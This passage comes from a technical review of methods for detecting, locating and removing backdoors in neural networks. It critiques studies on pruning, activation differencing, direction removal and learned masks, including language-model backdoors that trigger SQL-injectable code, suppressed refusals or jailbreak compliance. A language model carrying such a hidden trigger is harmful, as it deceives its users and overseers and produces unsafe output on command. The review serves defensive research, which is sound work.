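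This control does not solve a similar problem in the later layers. To tell a complete trigger phrase from its last word, a network has to combine neighbouring words, which any language model does in its early layers. A probe on a clean model might therefore also reach a high AUC by the fourth layer, in which case that layer would be where networks recognise phrases rather than where this one stores its backdoor. Training the same probes on a clean model would test this.

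The mean AUC was 0.998 when training had placed the attacker's text immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the text could come anywhere later. The labels may explain this gap. A triggered input counted as negative if the attacker's text did not appear within 50 tokens, so some probes had to separate triggered inputs from other triggered inputs, which is harder however the network stores the backdoor. The gap therefore does not rule out mere phrase recognition, even though a clean model's ability to recognise the phrase should not depend on where the attacker's text was placed in training.

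In another experiment, Reese and colleagues compared a clean model with two poisoned models, which also served as controls for each other. All three were versions of Gemma-2 with 9 billion parameters. Each poisoned model became condescending when a prompt contained its trigger word, which was "thick" for one and "seriously" for the other. The team measured attention, the weight that a language model gives to earlier words when it processes later ones. On five prompts with "thick", the model with that trigger gave the word more attention than the other two models did. The result for "seriously" was similar.

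The second poisoned model is useful because it was poisoned in the same way with a different word. Extra attention to "thick" in only one of the poisoned models must come from that model's own training, not from poisoning in general. An untriggered condition is impossible because attention to an absent word can't be measured. The main weaknesses are the small number of prompts and the averaging over 42 layers with 16 attention heads each, which doesn't show where in the model the extra attention occurs. The measure also includes attention from the model's own reply, and a condescending reply may refer back to different words than a polite one.

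### Language models before and after fine-tuning

Most backdoors in language models come from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. The original model is then a natural reference, and its internal features correspond to those of the poisoned version much more closely than the features of two networks trained from scratch correspond to each other.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) tests all four combinations of model and input. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters, on 5,000 programming examples. Examples whose prompts gave the year as 2023 contained a safe database query, while those that gave 2024 contained a query open to SQL injection, an attack in which a user inserts their own commands into a query. He then ran the same 2,500 prompts, 500 of them with the trigger, through both the original and the fine-tuned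 model.

For each prompt, Kumar subtracted the original model's activations from those of the fine-tuned model and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. Every difference contains the general effect of fine-tuning, but only those from triggered prompts also contain the effect of the backdoor. A feature that is active only on triggered prompts therefore isolates the backdoor, using the same subtraction as before in a different order.

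He compared this method with a crosscoder, an autoencoder that receives both models' activations side by side instead of their difference. For each feature, he called the 5% of prompts with the highest values "active" and calculated a score between 0 and 1 from precision (the share of active prompts that have the trigger), recall (the share of triggered prompts that are active) and the false positive rate:

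score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) × (1 − false positive rate)

The table gives the best feature's score in layer 18. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The last row was calculated from the formula and is not one of Kumar's results.

| | LoRA | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on differences | 0.400 | 0.400 |
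| Crosscoder | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| Feature active on a random 5% of prompts | 0.076 | 0.076 |

The highest possible score is 0.400. The threshold lets a feature mark only 5% of the 2,500 prompts, or 125, so even a perfect feature can mark only 125 of the 500 triggered prompts, which gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and a score of 0.4. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold produces these values mechanically once a feature's highest values all fall on triggered prompts. The best feature therefore did as well as the test allows, and its recall of 25% doesn't mean that it missed the other 75%. Nearly all the layers reach the maximum, so the test can't show whether one layer is better than another.

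The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. Kumar describes its best feature as barely better than random, but it is worse than random, even though he chose it from 30,720 features. This is possible only if the features were inactive on almost all the prompts, and the best one was active on 0.6% of triggered prompts and 0.3% of the others. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that crosscoder training favours features that both models share, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to subtle changes from fine-tuning. Either problem could explain a score near chance, but a score below chance suggests that this crosscoder had not trained properly. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the difference method than against crosscoders.

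The study also leaves open whether the feature is specific to the backdoor or would come from any rule about years. Fine-tuning taught the model to write one kind of code for 2023 and another for 2024, and the original model had learned neither. If Kumar had taught a second model to use a different harmless naming style for each year, its differences from the original might contain an equally clean feature. The study used only one small model and one random seed.

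Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for features that several backdoors have in common. They ran triggered prompts through the original Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and through three backdoored versions of it. The backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, refuse to work without a password, or print a threatening sentence. For each version, they listed the ten autoencoder features whose average activity differed most from the original. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

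With about 65,000 features, so much overlap is very unlikely to be coincidence. But this step ran both models only on triggered prompts, so the differences include everything that fine-tuning changed, not just the backdoor. Two of the three backdoors used training data from the same source, a set of instructions called Alpaca, and could share features for that reason. The password backdoor is a particular concern because its trigger restores normal behaviour. Both models answer normally on prompts with the password, so some of the features that differ may have little to do with misbehaviour. Running the same prompts without their triggers through both models would make it possible to subtract the differences that appear with or without the trigger.

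The detection results are stronger evidence that the features matter. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish triggered from clean prompts using ten features from the first backdoor, then applied it unchanged to other backdoors. Across six models, the AUC ranged from 0.60 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.81 for Gemma-3-12B. Because the triggers and behaviours vary, the classifier probably relies on more than the wording of one trigger. In a removal experiment, they also suppressed and amplified the five shared features to test whether the backdoors depend on them.

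### Matched training

In all these comparisons, the clean and poisoned models differ in ways besides the poison. Matched training removes as many of these other differences as possible. An experimenter trains two networks from the same starting weights, with the same random seed, on the same images in the same order. The only change is that some stop signs in the second network's data carry a yellow square and the label "speed limit".

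Training both networks from a common starting point reduces the ordinary variation between training runs, which can hide a small backdoor effect. If the networks stay close to that starting point, channel 5 in one also still roughly corresponds to channel 5 in the other, so one can compare individual channels and states instead of only summary numbers such as utilization.

Training the poisoned network from a finished clean one also keeps the two close, and it lowers the attack success rate only a little. Pang and colleagues compared poisoned models retrained from a clean model with poisoned models trained from scratch. The simplest attack succeeded 72.4% of the time after retraining and 76.9% from scratch. The largest gap among the five attacks was between 91.5% after retraining and 98.9% from scratch, and two attacks reached 100% with both methods. For a fair comparison, the clean model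 should receive the same amount of extra training on clean data. Otherwise, the effect of longer training may be mistaken for an effect of the poison.

By this standard, Kumar's original model is not a matched twin, because it was not fine-tuned. A matched twin would be fine-tuned on the same 5,000 prompts, but with safe code for both years.

Even when the clean and poisoned networks are perfectly matched, some differences between them may not come from the backdoor. Training can amplify tiny changes, so swapping a few images may make two networks diverge, whatever the images show. To measure this effect, one can train a third network from the same starting point, replacing the poisoned images with other clean, correctly labelled ones. If a unit differs as much between the two clean networks as between the original clean network and the poisoned one, the difference can't be attributed to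 the backdoor.

### Randomization tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes two tests of whether an explanation depends on what a network has learned. The parameter randomization test replaces the trained weights with random numbers, for example layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputes the explanation. The data randomization test trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels. An explanation fails if it looks the same after randomization. Some popular attribution maps failed, but Grad-CAM, which Pang and colleagues used, passed.

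For a backdoor, the second test should give each triggered image a random label and leave the ordinary images and their labels unchanged. The new network is then trained on just as many yellow squares, and on many wrong labels, but the square no longer predicts "speed limit". Shuffling all the labels would destroy the entire task along with the backdoor, so almost any explanation that depends on learning would change.

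| Test | The explanation stays the same | The explanation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | It comes from the architecture or the images | It depends on something the network learned |
| Random labels on triggered images only | It reflects exposure to the trigger or to wrong labels | It depends on the link between trigger and target class |

The weight test takes little compute, and it would suit both the word groups in the TrojAI autoencoders and the NIST team's coloured graphs. Words about quantity might already have similar input embeddings, in which case an autoencoder could group them even if the layers above had random weights. The label test requires new training runs, but only it can connect an explanation to the attacker's rule.

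Even so, a unit can pass both tests and do no more than relay the trigger's signal towards the output.

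## Removing units, directions and subgraphs to test whether they carry the backdoor

Ablation can separate the units a backdoor depends on from those that merely respond to its trigger. The researcher switches off a unit and shows the network a stop sign with a yellow square as the trigger. If the network now classifies the sign correctly, the unit's output affected the backdoor, which even a strong correlation between the unit's activation and the trigger could not establish.

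### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

A part is necessary if the attack fails without it. To test this, researchers remove the part and measure the attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's answer) and the accuracy on clean inputs. They check clean accuracy because removing the part can also stop the attack by damaging the whole network. A part is sufficient if it can produce the attacker's answer by itself. Researchers test this by deleting everything else, activating the part on clean inputs, or moving it into a clean network.

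Suppose a poisoned network has a detector unit for the yellow square, a relay unit that passes the signal on and an output unit that raises the "speed limit" score. Removing any one of them stops the attack, so removal doesn't show which one holds the attacker's rule. Activating the output unit alone gives "speed limit", but clean networks also need such a unit to recognise real speed limit signs. If a second relay carries the same signal, removing either one alone changes nothing, and someone who tests one unit at a time will wrongly conclude that the relays don't matter.

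A fair test therefore needs two controls:

- **Random parts of equal size.** If removing 50 chosen channels cuts attack success from 100% to 30%, but removing 50 random channels from the same layer cuts it to 40%, the choice of channels explains little of the drop.
- **The same removal in a clean model.** If a clean network can no longer recognise speed limit signs without its version of the output unit, that unit does ordinary work and the backdoor merely uses it.

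The second control is easiest with matched training, because units in the two networks still correspond. Otherwise, the researcher has to repeat the selection procedure on the clean model.

The method of removal also matters, because setting a channel to zero when its activation is normally around 5 gives later layers a combination of values that never occurred in training. With a matched pair of clean and poisoned models, a researcher could instead copy the unit's weights from the clean one into the poisoned one, which removes only what poisoned training changed. Copying the poisoned weights into the clean model would test whether the unit is sufficient to produce the backdoor.

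### Pruning channels

Pruning means deleting parts of a trained network, usually to make it smaller. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, used it against backdoors after observing that some neurons respond to the trigger but stay nearly inactive on clean images. Their method has four steps:

1. Run clean images through the network and record the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer.
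2. Delete channels one by one, starting with the least active.
3. Stop when clean accuracy falls below a chosen limit.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean images.

In the best case, attack success fell to 0% and clean accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. The last step, fine-tuning, is meant to counter attackers who expect pruning and train the backdoor into channels that clean images also use. It improves the defence, but it can change every remaining weight, so a successful repair no longer shows that the deleted channels carried the backdoor.

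Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for sensitive neurons instead of inactive ones. They multiplied each neuron's weights by a mask value m between 0 and 1 and chose the masks by solving

min over m of [ α L(m) + (1 − α) × max over δ, ξ of L(m + δ, ξ) ]

Here, L is the network's error on clean images, and α sets the balance between the two terms. δ and ξ are relative changes to each neuron's weights and bias, no larger than a limit ε. With ε = 0.4, for example, an unmasked weight of 2 can move between 1.2 and 2.8. The inner maximum finds the changes that raise the error most, and the outer minimum finds masks that keep the error low despite them. In a poisoned network, small changes to a few neurons can make it predict the target class even without a trigger, so the masks of those neurons fall. Wu and Wang then delete the neurons with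 the lowest mask values. They needed as little as 1% of the clean training data.

Pruning can also be used to detect backdoored models. In *Baseline Pruning-Based Approach to Trojan Detection in Neural Networks*, Bajcsy and Majurski (2021) of NIST pruned each suspect model in several ways, measured the clean accuracy of each pruned version and gave these accuracies to a classifier. The classifier was right for about 70% of the models in Round 1 of TrojAI and 82% in Round 2, compared with 50% for guessing. As in Sikka and colleagues' detector, clean models are the baseline for how accuracy normally falls. But the method never measures attack success, so it doesn't show whether any deleted filter belonged to the backdoor.

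#### When pruning fails

Pruning alone has done less well in recent evaluations. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) guides pruning with an estimate of how the trigger shifts the network's internal activations. After pruning, one attack on CIFAR-10 still had a success rate of 69.89%, and an attack that blends a pattern into the whole image had a success rate of 56.08% on a set of German traffic signs. Fine-tuning after pruning preserved accuracy but often restored the backdoor. The success rate of BadNets, a standard patch attack, returned to 100% on CIFAR-10.

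For the backdoor to revive, much of the attacker's rule must have survived in the remaining weights, and pruning had only interrupted its path to the output. Repairs of this kind fine-tune on clean images, which contain no triggers and so cannot teach the network the rule again.

*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tested the first stage of Fine-Pruning on spiking neural networks, which process brief pulses instead of continuous activations. The attack was "clean-label", meaning every poisoned training example kept its correct label. The experiment pruned the least active neurons in the second-to-last layer until clean accuracy had fallen by four points. Attack success did not change in three configurations and fell by at most 0.28 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in the others. The two largest drops, 0.25 and 0.28, had standard errors of 0.14 and 0.27, so they may be due to chance.

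The paper's explanation, that the trigger activates neurons that clean inputs also use, fits the result. Its reason for expecting this, that a clean-label attacker never changes the weights directly, is less convincing. An attacker who mislabels training images doesn't change them directly either, and Fine-Pruning found inactive neurons in networks poisoned that way.

Pruned language models also still misclassify some triggered texts. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025), several strategies kept clean accuracy between 91% and 93%, but 28% to 36% of triggered texts still got the wrong label. The attacks included HiddenKiller, which rewrites a sentence in a particular grammatical form, and StyleBkd, which changes its style. Rewriting can make a sentence harder for any model to classify, so some of these errors may not come from the backdoor. A clean model's error rate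 on the same texts would show how many.

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* that earlier pruning methods often fail to identify the parameters responsible for the backdoor. They train a mask to remove the backdoor and require its inverse to preserve it. The mask thus tests whether the selected parameters are necessary for the backdoor, and the inverse tests whether they are sufficient. They report that their method outperforms earlier pruning methods and is competitive with fine-tuning.

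#### Does a backdoor disappear before general ability?

If a backdoor occupies a small part of a language model, pruning should damage the backdoor more than the model's general ability. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this with five pruning strategies, including random pruning. Some of their backdoors stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and others made its answers strongly negative in tone. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The table gives approximate averages. The first MMLU score is inferred from their statement that the pruned models kept about 75% of it.

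| Backdoor | What they removed | Attack success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops refusals | nothing | 21% | 0.58 |
| Stops refusals | 50% of attention heads | 10% | 0.43–0.45 |
| Stops refusals | 50% of MLP layers | 7% | 0.43–0.45 |
| Stops refusals | 50% of all weights | 2% | 0.30 |
| Negative tone | nothing | 46% | 0.58 |
| Negative tone | 50% of heads or MLP layers | 26% | 0.44 |

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the backdoor for suppressing refusals uses a sparser circuit than general knowledge does, while the negative tone is at least as widely distributed as general ability.

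The difference shrinks after accounting for guessing. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing scores 0.25. Measured from that level, the models pruned for the first backdoor kept roughly 55% to 60% of their ability. Their attack success fell to 48% of its original value when attention heads were removed, which is hardly different from the drop in ability, and to 33% when MLP layers were removed. The judge also counts an attack as successful only if the answer does the harmful thing requested, and a model that has lost much of its ability will do that less often even if the backdoor is intact.

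At 90% pruning, attack success for the negative tone rose to between 61% and 81%, although MMLU accuracy had fallen to chance. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the backdoor persists and may even grow stronger. The judge, itself a language model, may instead misclassify broken text as negative. Pruning the matched clean models and judging their answers would help decide between these explanations. *ToxScreen* includes a clean model for every configuration, but the pruning experiment used only the backdoored ones.

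### Removing a direction

A backdoor spread over many neurons may still follow a single direction in activation space, like those the linear probes used. For example, it might raise neuron 3 a little, raise neuron 20 twice as much and lower neuron 8. Removing that direction leaves every neuron in place.

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues tested this idea on image classifiers in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026). A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each as a list of numbers, called a token. An extra token, [CLS], collects the information used to classify the image. Each block of the network processes the tokens and adds the results to them, so the tokens carry information from block to block.

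To find the direction at a layer, the researchers run pairs of images through the poisoned network, with and without the trigger, and average the differences:

r = average of (activations with trigger − activations without trigger)

If two images give (1, 2) and (3, 0) without the trigger and (4, 2) and (6, 2) with it, the differences are (3, 0) and (3, 2), and their average is r = (3, 1). Averaging reduces the influence of individual images. In the four-way comparison, r corresponds to D − C, so it still includes the trigger's ordinary effect.

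Karayalçin and colleagues then used r in three ways. They added it to the activations of clean images to see whether the network would choose the target class. They subtracted it from the activations of triggered images to see whether the true class would return. Finally, they removed it from the weights with the formula

W_new = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

where r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1. If r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and a matrix would output (5, 0), the part along r̂ is 5 × 0.6 = 3. The formula subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along r̂. They changed the initial embedding and every attention and MLP output matrix in this way, so that none of them could write along the direction any more.

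The table gives averages for 33 networks in which the attack originally worked at least 90% of the time. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are collections of photographs with 100 and 200 classes.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 12 | 13 | 8 | 33 |
| Attack success before | 97.6% | 96.9% | 99.0% | 97.7% |
| Clean images sent to the target class by adding r to all tokens | 96.5% | 87.5% | 99.5% | 93.7% |
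| Attack success after removal from the weights | 0.3% | 15.9% | 1.3% | 6.7% |
| Clean accuracy before | 95.4% | 78.6% | 70.7% | 82.8% |
| Clean accuracy after | 93.9% | 78.0% | 70.4% | 82.0% |
| Triggered images read correctly after | 84.6% | 51.4% | 56.4% | 64.7% |

Removing r from the weights stopped nearly every attack with little loss of accuracy. Subtracting r while the model processed triggered images was less effective, restoring the true class for only 53.8% of them on average, even when applied to all tokens.

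#### Differences between triggers

The exception was an attack on CIFAR-100 that blends a cartoon picture into the whole image. In one such network, removing a single direction lowered the attack's success rate only from 99.5% to 53.9%. Every part of the cartoon looks different, so the network has to detect different features in different patches, and one direction may not cover them all. That can't be the whole explanation, because removing a direction worked against the same attack on CIFAR-10.

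The layer at which the direction takes effect also depends on the trigger. For fixed patches, adding r to all tokens works from the earliest layers, while adding it only to [CLS] starts to work at much later layers. Adding the full set of differences near the input is almost the same as pasting the patch into the picture, so the early success is expected and gives little evidence about where the network stores the rule.

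Subtler triggers reach [CLS] in earlier layers. Karayalçin and colleagues studied WaNet, which warps the image slightly, SSBA, which adds faint noise that differs from image to image, and BPP, which reduces the number of colour levels. They attribute the earlier effect to traces that the network can detect in each patch separately. For SSBA, the effect on [CLS] began around layer 5 or 6 in networks trained on three different data sets.

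#### What else disappears with the direction

The appendix gives cautionary figures for six CIFAR-100 networks, showing recall before and after removal, apparently for the target class. Recall here is the share of clean images of that class that the network recognises.

| Attack | Attack success | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.7% → 0.0% | 91% → 70% |
| Blended cartoon | 99.5% → 53.9% | 92% → 81% |
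| WaNet | 75.8% → 0.0% | 75% → 14% |
| SSBA | 98.0% → 0.1% | 89% → 74% |
| BPP | 98.2% → 0.0% | 73% → 38% |
| TrojanNN (a patch attack) | 99.7% → 0.0% | 90% → 0% |

After removal, the TrojanNN network recognised no images of this class. If it is the target class, the attack failed at least partly because the network could no longer output that class. Clean accuracy barely reflects this damage, because with 100 equally common classes, losing one completely lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point.

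The BadNets and SSBA networks provide better evidence, because the attack disappeared while most of the recall remained. Every network except the one with the blended cartoon also went back to classifying many triggered images correctly.

Removing a random direction would be a weak control, because each token in this transformer is a vector of 768 numbers and losing one arbitrary direction should hardly matter. A stronger control would remove the ordinary direction of the target class, calculated from clean images of that class and of the others. If that also stopped the attack, r might represent the target class more than the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues tested only backdoored networks, so they do not show what the same procedure does to a clean one.

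Finding r also requires the trigger, and Karayalçin and colleagues say the method is not meant as a defence. They also propose a detector that needs neither the trigger nor images. It checks whether early layers write unusually strongly towards the output direction of one class. It easily detects WaNet and BPP, often gives borderline results for SSBA, and fails for patch triggers.

### Learning which subgraph to remove

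The NIST team selected its subgraphs by eye. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, had an optimisation procedure choose them in two language models, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They planted three backdoors with LoRA fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned:

- **Refusal:** the model refuses to answer when the prompt begins with a nonsense phrase in mock Latin.
- **Jailbreak:** the model produces harmful content when the prompt contains the letters "cf".
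- **Mislabel:** the model misclassifies news texts rewritten as poetry.

In the main experiments, any "neuron" could be removed, meaning any single output of a weight matrix in the attention or MLP parts. Each neuron has an adjustable number z, which a sigmoid function turns into a value m between 0 and 1. If m is above 0.5, the neuron stays; otherwise, its output is set to zero.

This on/off rule makes training difficult because moving m from 0.70 to 0.69 doesn't change the model's answer, and so provides no information about which way to adjust z. Yu and colleagues use a standard method, the straight-through estimator, which applies the rule when calculating the model's answer but ignores the rounding when calculating how to adjust z. Many small adjustments can then lower a neuron's m from 0.70 to 0.49, which switches the neuron off.

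They train two masks together on 100 examples:

- The clean mask should give normal answers with and without the trigger, and keep as many neurons as possible.
- The backdoor mask should give the attacker's output on triggered prompts and something else on clean ones, and keep as few neurons as possible.

The training also penalises overlap between the masks. The removal test deletes everything outside the clean mask. In the table, "other data" means prompts from a different source than those used to plant the backdoor.

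| Model and backdoor | Neurons removed | Attack success | Attack success on other data | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, refusal | 0.42% | 100% → 0.0% | 100% → 0.4% | 68.8% → 67.2% |
| LLaMA, jailbreak | 0.13% | 90.6% → 5.5% | 96.1% → 5.5% | 69.4% → 67.9% |
| LLaMA, mislabel | 0.14% | 100% → 15.2% | 100% → 30.1% | 69.7% → 66.4% |
| Qwen, refusal | 0.18% | 98.8% → 1.2% | 99.6% → 5.5% | 75.5% → 75.7% |
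| Qwen, jailbreak | 0.13% | 85.6% → 6.3% | 89.5% → 6.3% | 76.1% → 74.6% |
| Qwen, mislabel | 0.08% | 100% → 10.9% | 100% → 6.6% | 77.2% → 76.3% |

For the refusal backdoor in LLaMA, Yu and colleagues also checked answer quality with ROUGE, which measures how much of a reference text's wording an answer shares. On triggered prompts, the score rose from 2.9% to 52.7%, close to the original model's 50.1%. The repaired model was therefore answering these prompts again, instead of failing in some new way. Its scores on school mathematics problems and on choosing plausible continuations of a text hardly changed. However, its ROUGE score on clean prompts fell from 80.2% to 72.1%, a loss that the mathematics and continuation tests did not detect.

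Another experiment shows why measuring attack success alone is not enough. When Yu and colleagues left out the straight-through estimator, attack success again fell to 0%, but so did ROUGE and the score on mathematics problems, and MMLU fell to 25.9%, about the level of guessing. The model lost almost all its other abilities along with the backdoor, although the reported share of neurons removed was only 0.10%.

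Removing a small subgraph is therefore not always harmless, and its size alone does not show that it is special. Yu and colleagues do not report the effect of removing a random 0.42% of the neurons. They also do not report applying the masks to a model without the backdoor, or repeating the search for masks in such a model.

#### The backdoor subgraph by itself

The backdoor mask tests whether a subgraph is enough to produce the backdoor behavior. For the refusal backdoor in LLaMA, the mask keeps about 1.7% of the neurons. With everything else switched off, this subgraph still produced the attacker's refusal on all triggered prompts and almost no clean ones.

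But learning a mask is a form of training, so it may create a behaviour as well as find one. Because the refusal is a fixed text and the procedure can choose among a huge number of neuron combinations, it might assemble a subgraph that gives the refusal in response to the nonsense phrase even in the original LLaMA, which never learned the backdoor. Running the same search on the original model would show whether this happens.

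Nearly all of the backdoor subgraph that Yu and colleagues find in LLaMA lies inside the part of the model that the removal test leaves intact. The backdoor mask keeps 1.7% of the neurons, and the neurons kept by both masks also make up 1.70%. This is evidence against their other conclusion, that the backdoor is structurally separate from ordinary abilities. They base it on the two masks sharing few neurons, but the overlap is small only because the backdoor subgraph is small.

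The two tests therefore concern mostly different neurons. Allowing for rounding, at most about an eighth of the 0.42% that Yu and colleagues removed can belong to the subgraph that reproduces the backdoor. The neurons in that subgraph produce the refusal on their own, but not in the repaired model, where nearly all the ordinary neurons are also active. So their ability to produce the refusal alone does not show that they carry the backdoor in the complete model.

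### Where a backdoor is stored and where it can be interrupted

Removing a sparse subgraph may stop a backdoor even if the backdoor behavior originates elsewhere in the network. The subgraph may be only one of several whose removal would have this effect.

*SafeSeek* supports this interpretation. Removing 0.42% of the neurons stopped the refusal backdoor in LLaMA, but removing 3.61% of the attention heads and no individual neurons also reduced attack success to 6.6%. Removing 1.37% of the heads and 0.59% of the neurons together reduced it to 0.8%. These selections may overlap, since heads contain neurons, but the heads-only selection left the MLPs untouched. Fine-tuning on clean data also eliminated the backdoor, whether Yu and colleagues changed only the neurons in the backdoor subgraph or used ordinary LoRA.

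The experimenters could run a more direct test because they planted the backdoors in a clean model and know exactly how poisoned training changed its weights. The backdoor must lie in those changes. They could undo the changes only in the neurons that the mask removes. If the attack stopped, those neurons would hold a necessary part of what poisoned training had changed. They could also add only those neurons' changes to the original model. If the attack then appeared, those changes would be enough to plant the backdoor, which is much closer to showing where it is stored.

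Fine-tuning a repaired model on clean data is another test, but the result is clear only if the backdoor returns, as the BadNets backdoor did after pruning. If it doesn't, fine-tuning may have erased any part of the backdoor that the removal missed.

### Backdoors that survive repair

The TrojAI programme compared repairs on both poisoned and clean image classifiers. Reese and colleagues report the results for simple weight pruning and two versions of a method by SRI International. The SRI method uses a separate network, trained on known clean and poisoned models, to inspect a classifier's activations, and then either rejects a suspicious input or corrects the activations.

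| Method | Attack success left | Clean accuracy, poisoned models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Rejecting inputs | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Fidelity is the share of attack success a repair removes multiplied by the share of clean accuracy it preserves. For clean models, it is only the share of accuracy preserved. If all the models started near 100%, pruning scores 0.76 × 0.71 = 0.54 on the poisoned models and 0.51 on the clean ones, or about 0.52 on average. The same calculation gives 0.94 for correcting activations, which matches the report's text, so the 0.97 in its table is probably an error.

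The pruning results show why a removal experiment needs to include clean models. After pruning, the clean models had an accuracy of only 0.51, compared with 0.71 for the poisoned ones, so a test on poisoned models alone would have greatly underestimated the damage. The best method does not change the classifier's weights and acts only while the classifier processes an image, so its success does not mean that anyone has located or deleted the backdoor.

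Some repairs that do change the weights also don't show where the backdoor is. Selective Amnesia, which Reese and colleagues also describe, retrains a model on randomly labelled clean data until it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor. It then teaches the model the normal task again with a small set of correctly labelled examples. This can remove a backdoor without anyone knowing the trigger or which units were involved.

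Reese and colleagues conclude that no one has yet found a way to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance, and that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean. They add that most repairs rely on rules of thumb, which an attacker who knows them can easily defeat.

Even a low remaining success rate can be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. Weight pruning left a success rate of 0.24. If attempts succeed independently at that rate, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.76^10, or about 94%. At a rate of 0.07, it is still about 52%. Attempts may not be independent, however, because the same triggered images may fail every time.

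## Clean models that look poisoned and poisoned models that look clean

Comparing a clean model with a poisoned one helps only if the clean model has no backdoor of its own and the planted backdoor leaves a detectable trace. Either condition can fail. Networks trained on unpoisoned data can respond to some patches as if an attacker had planted a backdoor, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no practical test can detect.

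### Natural backdoors

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) searched 56 normally trained models for input changes that act like triggers. The models came from public collections and included 40 image classifiers and 14 language models. For each one, an optimization procedure looked for a change that was small by some measure but made the model assign most inputs to a wrong class. The search found 315 of these natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65.

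Some natural backdoors are nearly as reliable as planted ones. In one VGG16 image classifier, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, less than 1% of the picture, caused the model to assign 93.82% of 50,000 test photographs to the same class. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the classification of 90% of the test reviews.

Tao and colleagues consider the composition of the training data the main cause, though architecture and training procedure also matter. Reese and colleagues give a hypothetical example with satellite images. Schools often have a football pitch and military bases rarely do, so a network may learn that a pitch means "school". It will then misclassify a base that has one, and an adversary who knew this could build a pitch to hide a base.

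A clean model should return the source class even when the trigger is present, according to the equations that define a backdoor. A clean model with a natural backdoor returns the target class instead, so "clean" refers only to how a network was trained.

How a natural weakness affects a four-way comparison depends on whether the reference network shares it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patch fools the suspect network on 90% of stop signs and a clean network trained on the same signs on 88%. Subtracting leaves only 2 percentage points that could be due to poisoned training. But if the clean network learned from different pictures, the patch may not work on it at all, and the natural weakness would look like an effect of poisoning.

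### The search among TrojAI's clean models

Reese and colleagues looked for natural backdoors among the clean models of the TrojAI contest, starting with those that at least half the teams had misjudged. They prefer the term "natural vulnerability" because "trojan" implies intent.

| Round | Clean test models | Misjudged by at least half of the teams |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 144 | 11 |
| 4 | 144 | 6 |
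| 5 | 252 | 36 |
| 9 | 216 | 22 |
| 11 | 108 | 1 |
| All rounds, 1 to 12 | 1,730 | 126 |

About 7% of the clean models were therefore candidates. To find out what they had in common, the team compared their training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of the same size. In Round 4, the only setting that stood out was the strength of adversarial training, which makes a network resist adversarial examples. Most of the candidates had received the strongest version. In Round 5, half of the candidates were trained on just one of the 11 data sets, a collection of Amazon grocery reviews.

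These patterns do not show that the candidates had backdoors. The networks may have learned shortcuts from the grocery reviews, or the reviews may have differed too much from the other data sets for the detectors to work well. Reese and colleagues mention both explanations and do not choose between them.

#### Patches on traffic signs

A more direct test used the traffic-sign models of Round 11. For both clean and poisoned models, the team optimized patches of three sizes to make the network misread signs in a consistent way, and placed them either on the sign or in the background. The small patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, as the contest's real triggers did.

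In some poisoned models, the search rediscovered the planted trigger. Of the small patches on the sign that were for a class with a planted trigger and succeeded more than 80% of the time, 73% led to the same wrong answer as that trigger. After the team excluded patches that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger, clean and poisoned models gave similar results. None of the remaining small patches on a sign succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time.

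Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities are a different class of attack from planted triggers and did not distort the contest's scores. The results support this for Round 11, but they are weak evidence on whether natural vulnerabilities cause false alarms, because the teams widely misjudged only one clean model in that round. Round 3, which also consisted of traffic-sign classifiers, had 11 widely misjudged clean models and would have allowed a better test.

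An 80% threshold would not always separate natural triggers from planted ones, since the natural patch for VGG16 succeeded 93.82% of the time. The difference may be due to the models, because the Round 11 networks classified artificial signs and had defences against adversarial examples, while VGG16 had learned from ordinary photographs.

#### Satellite pictures and language models

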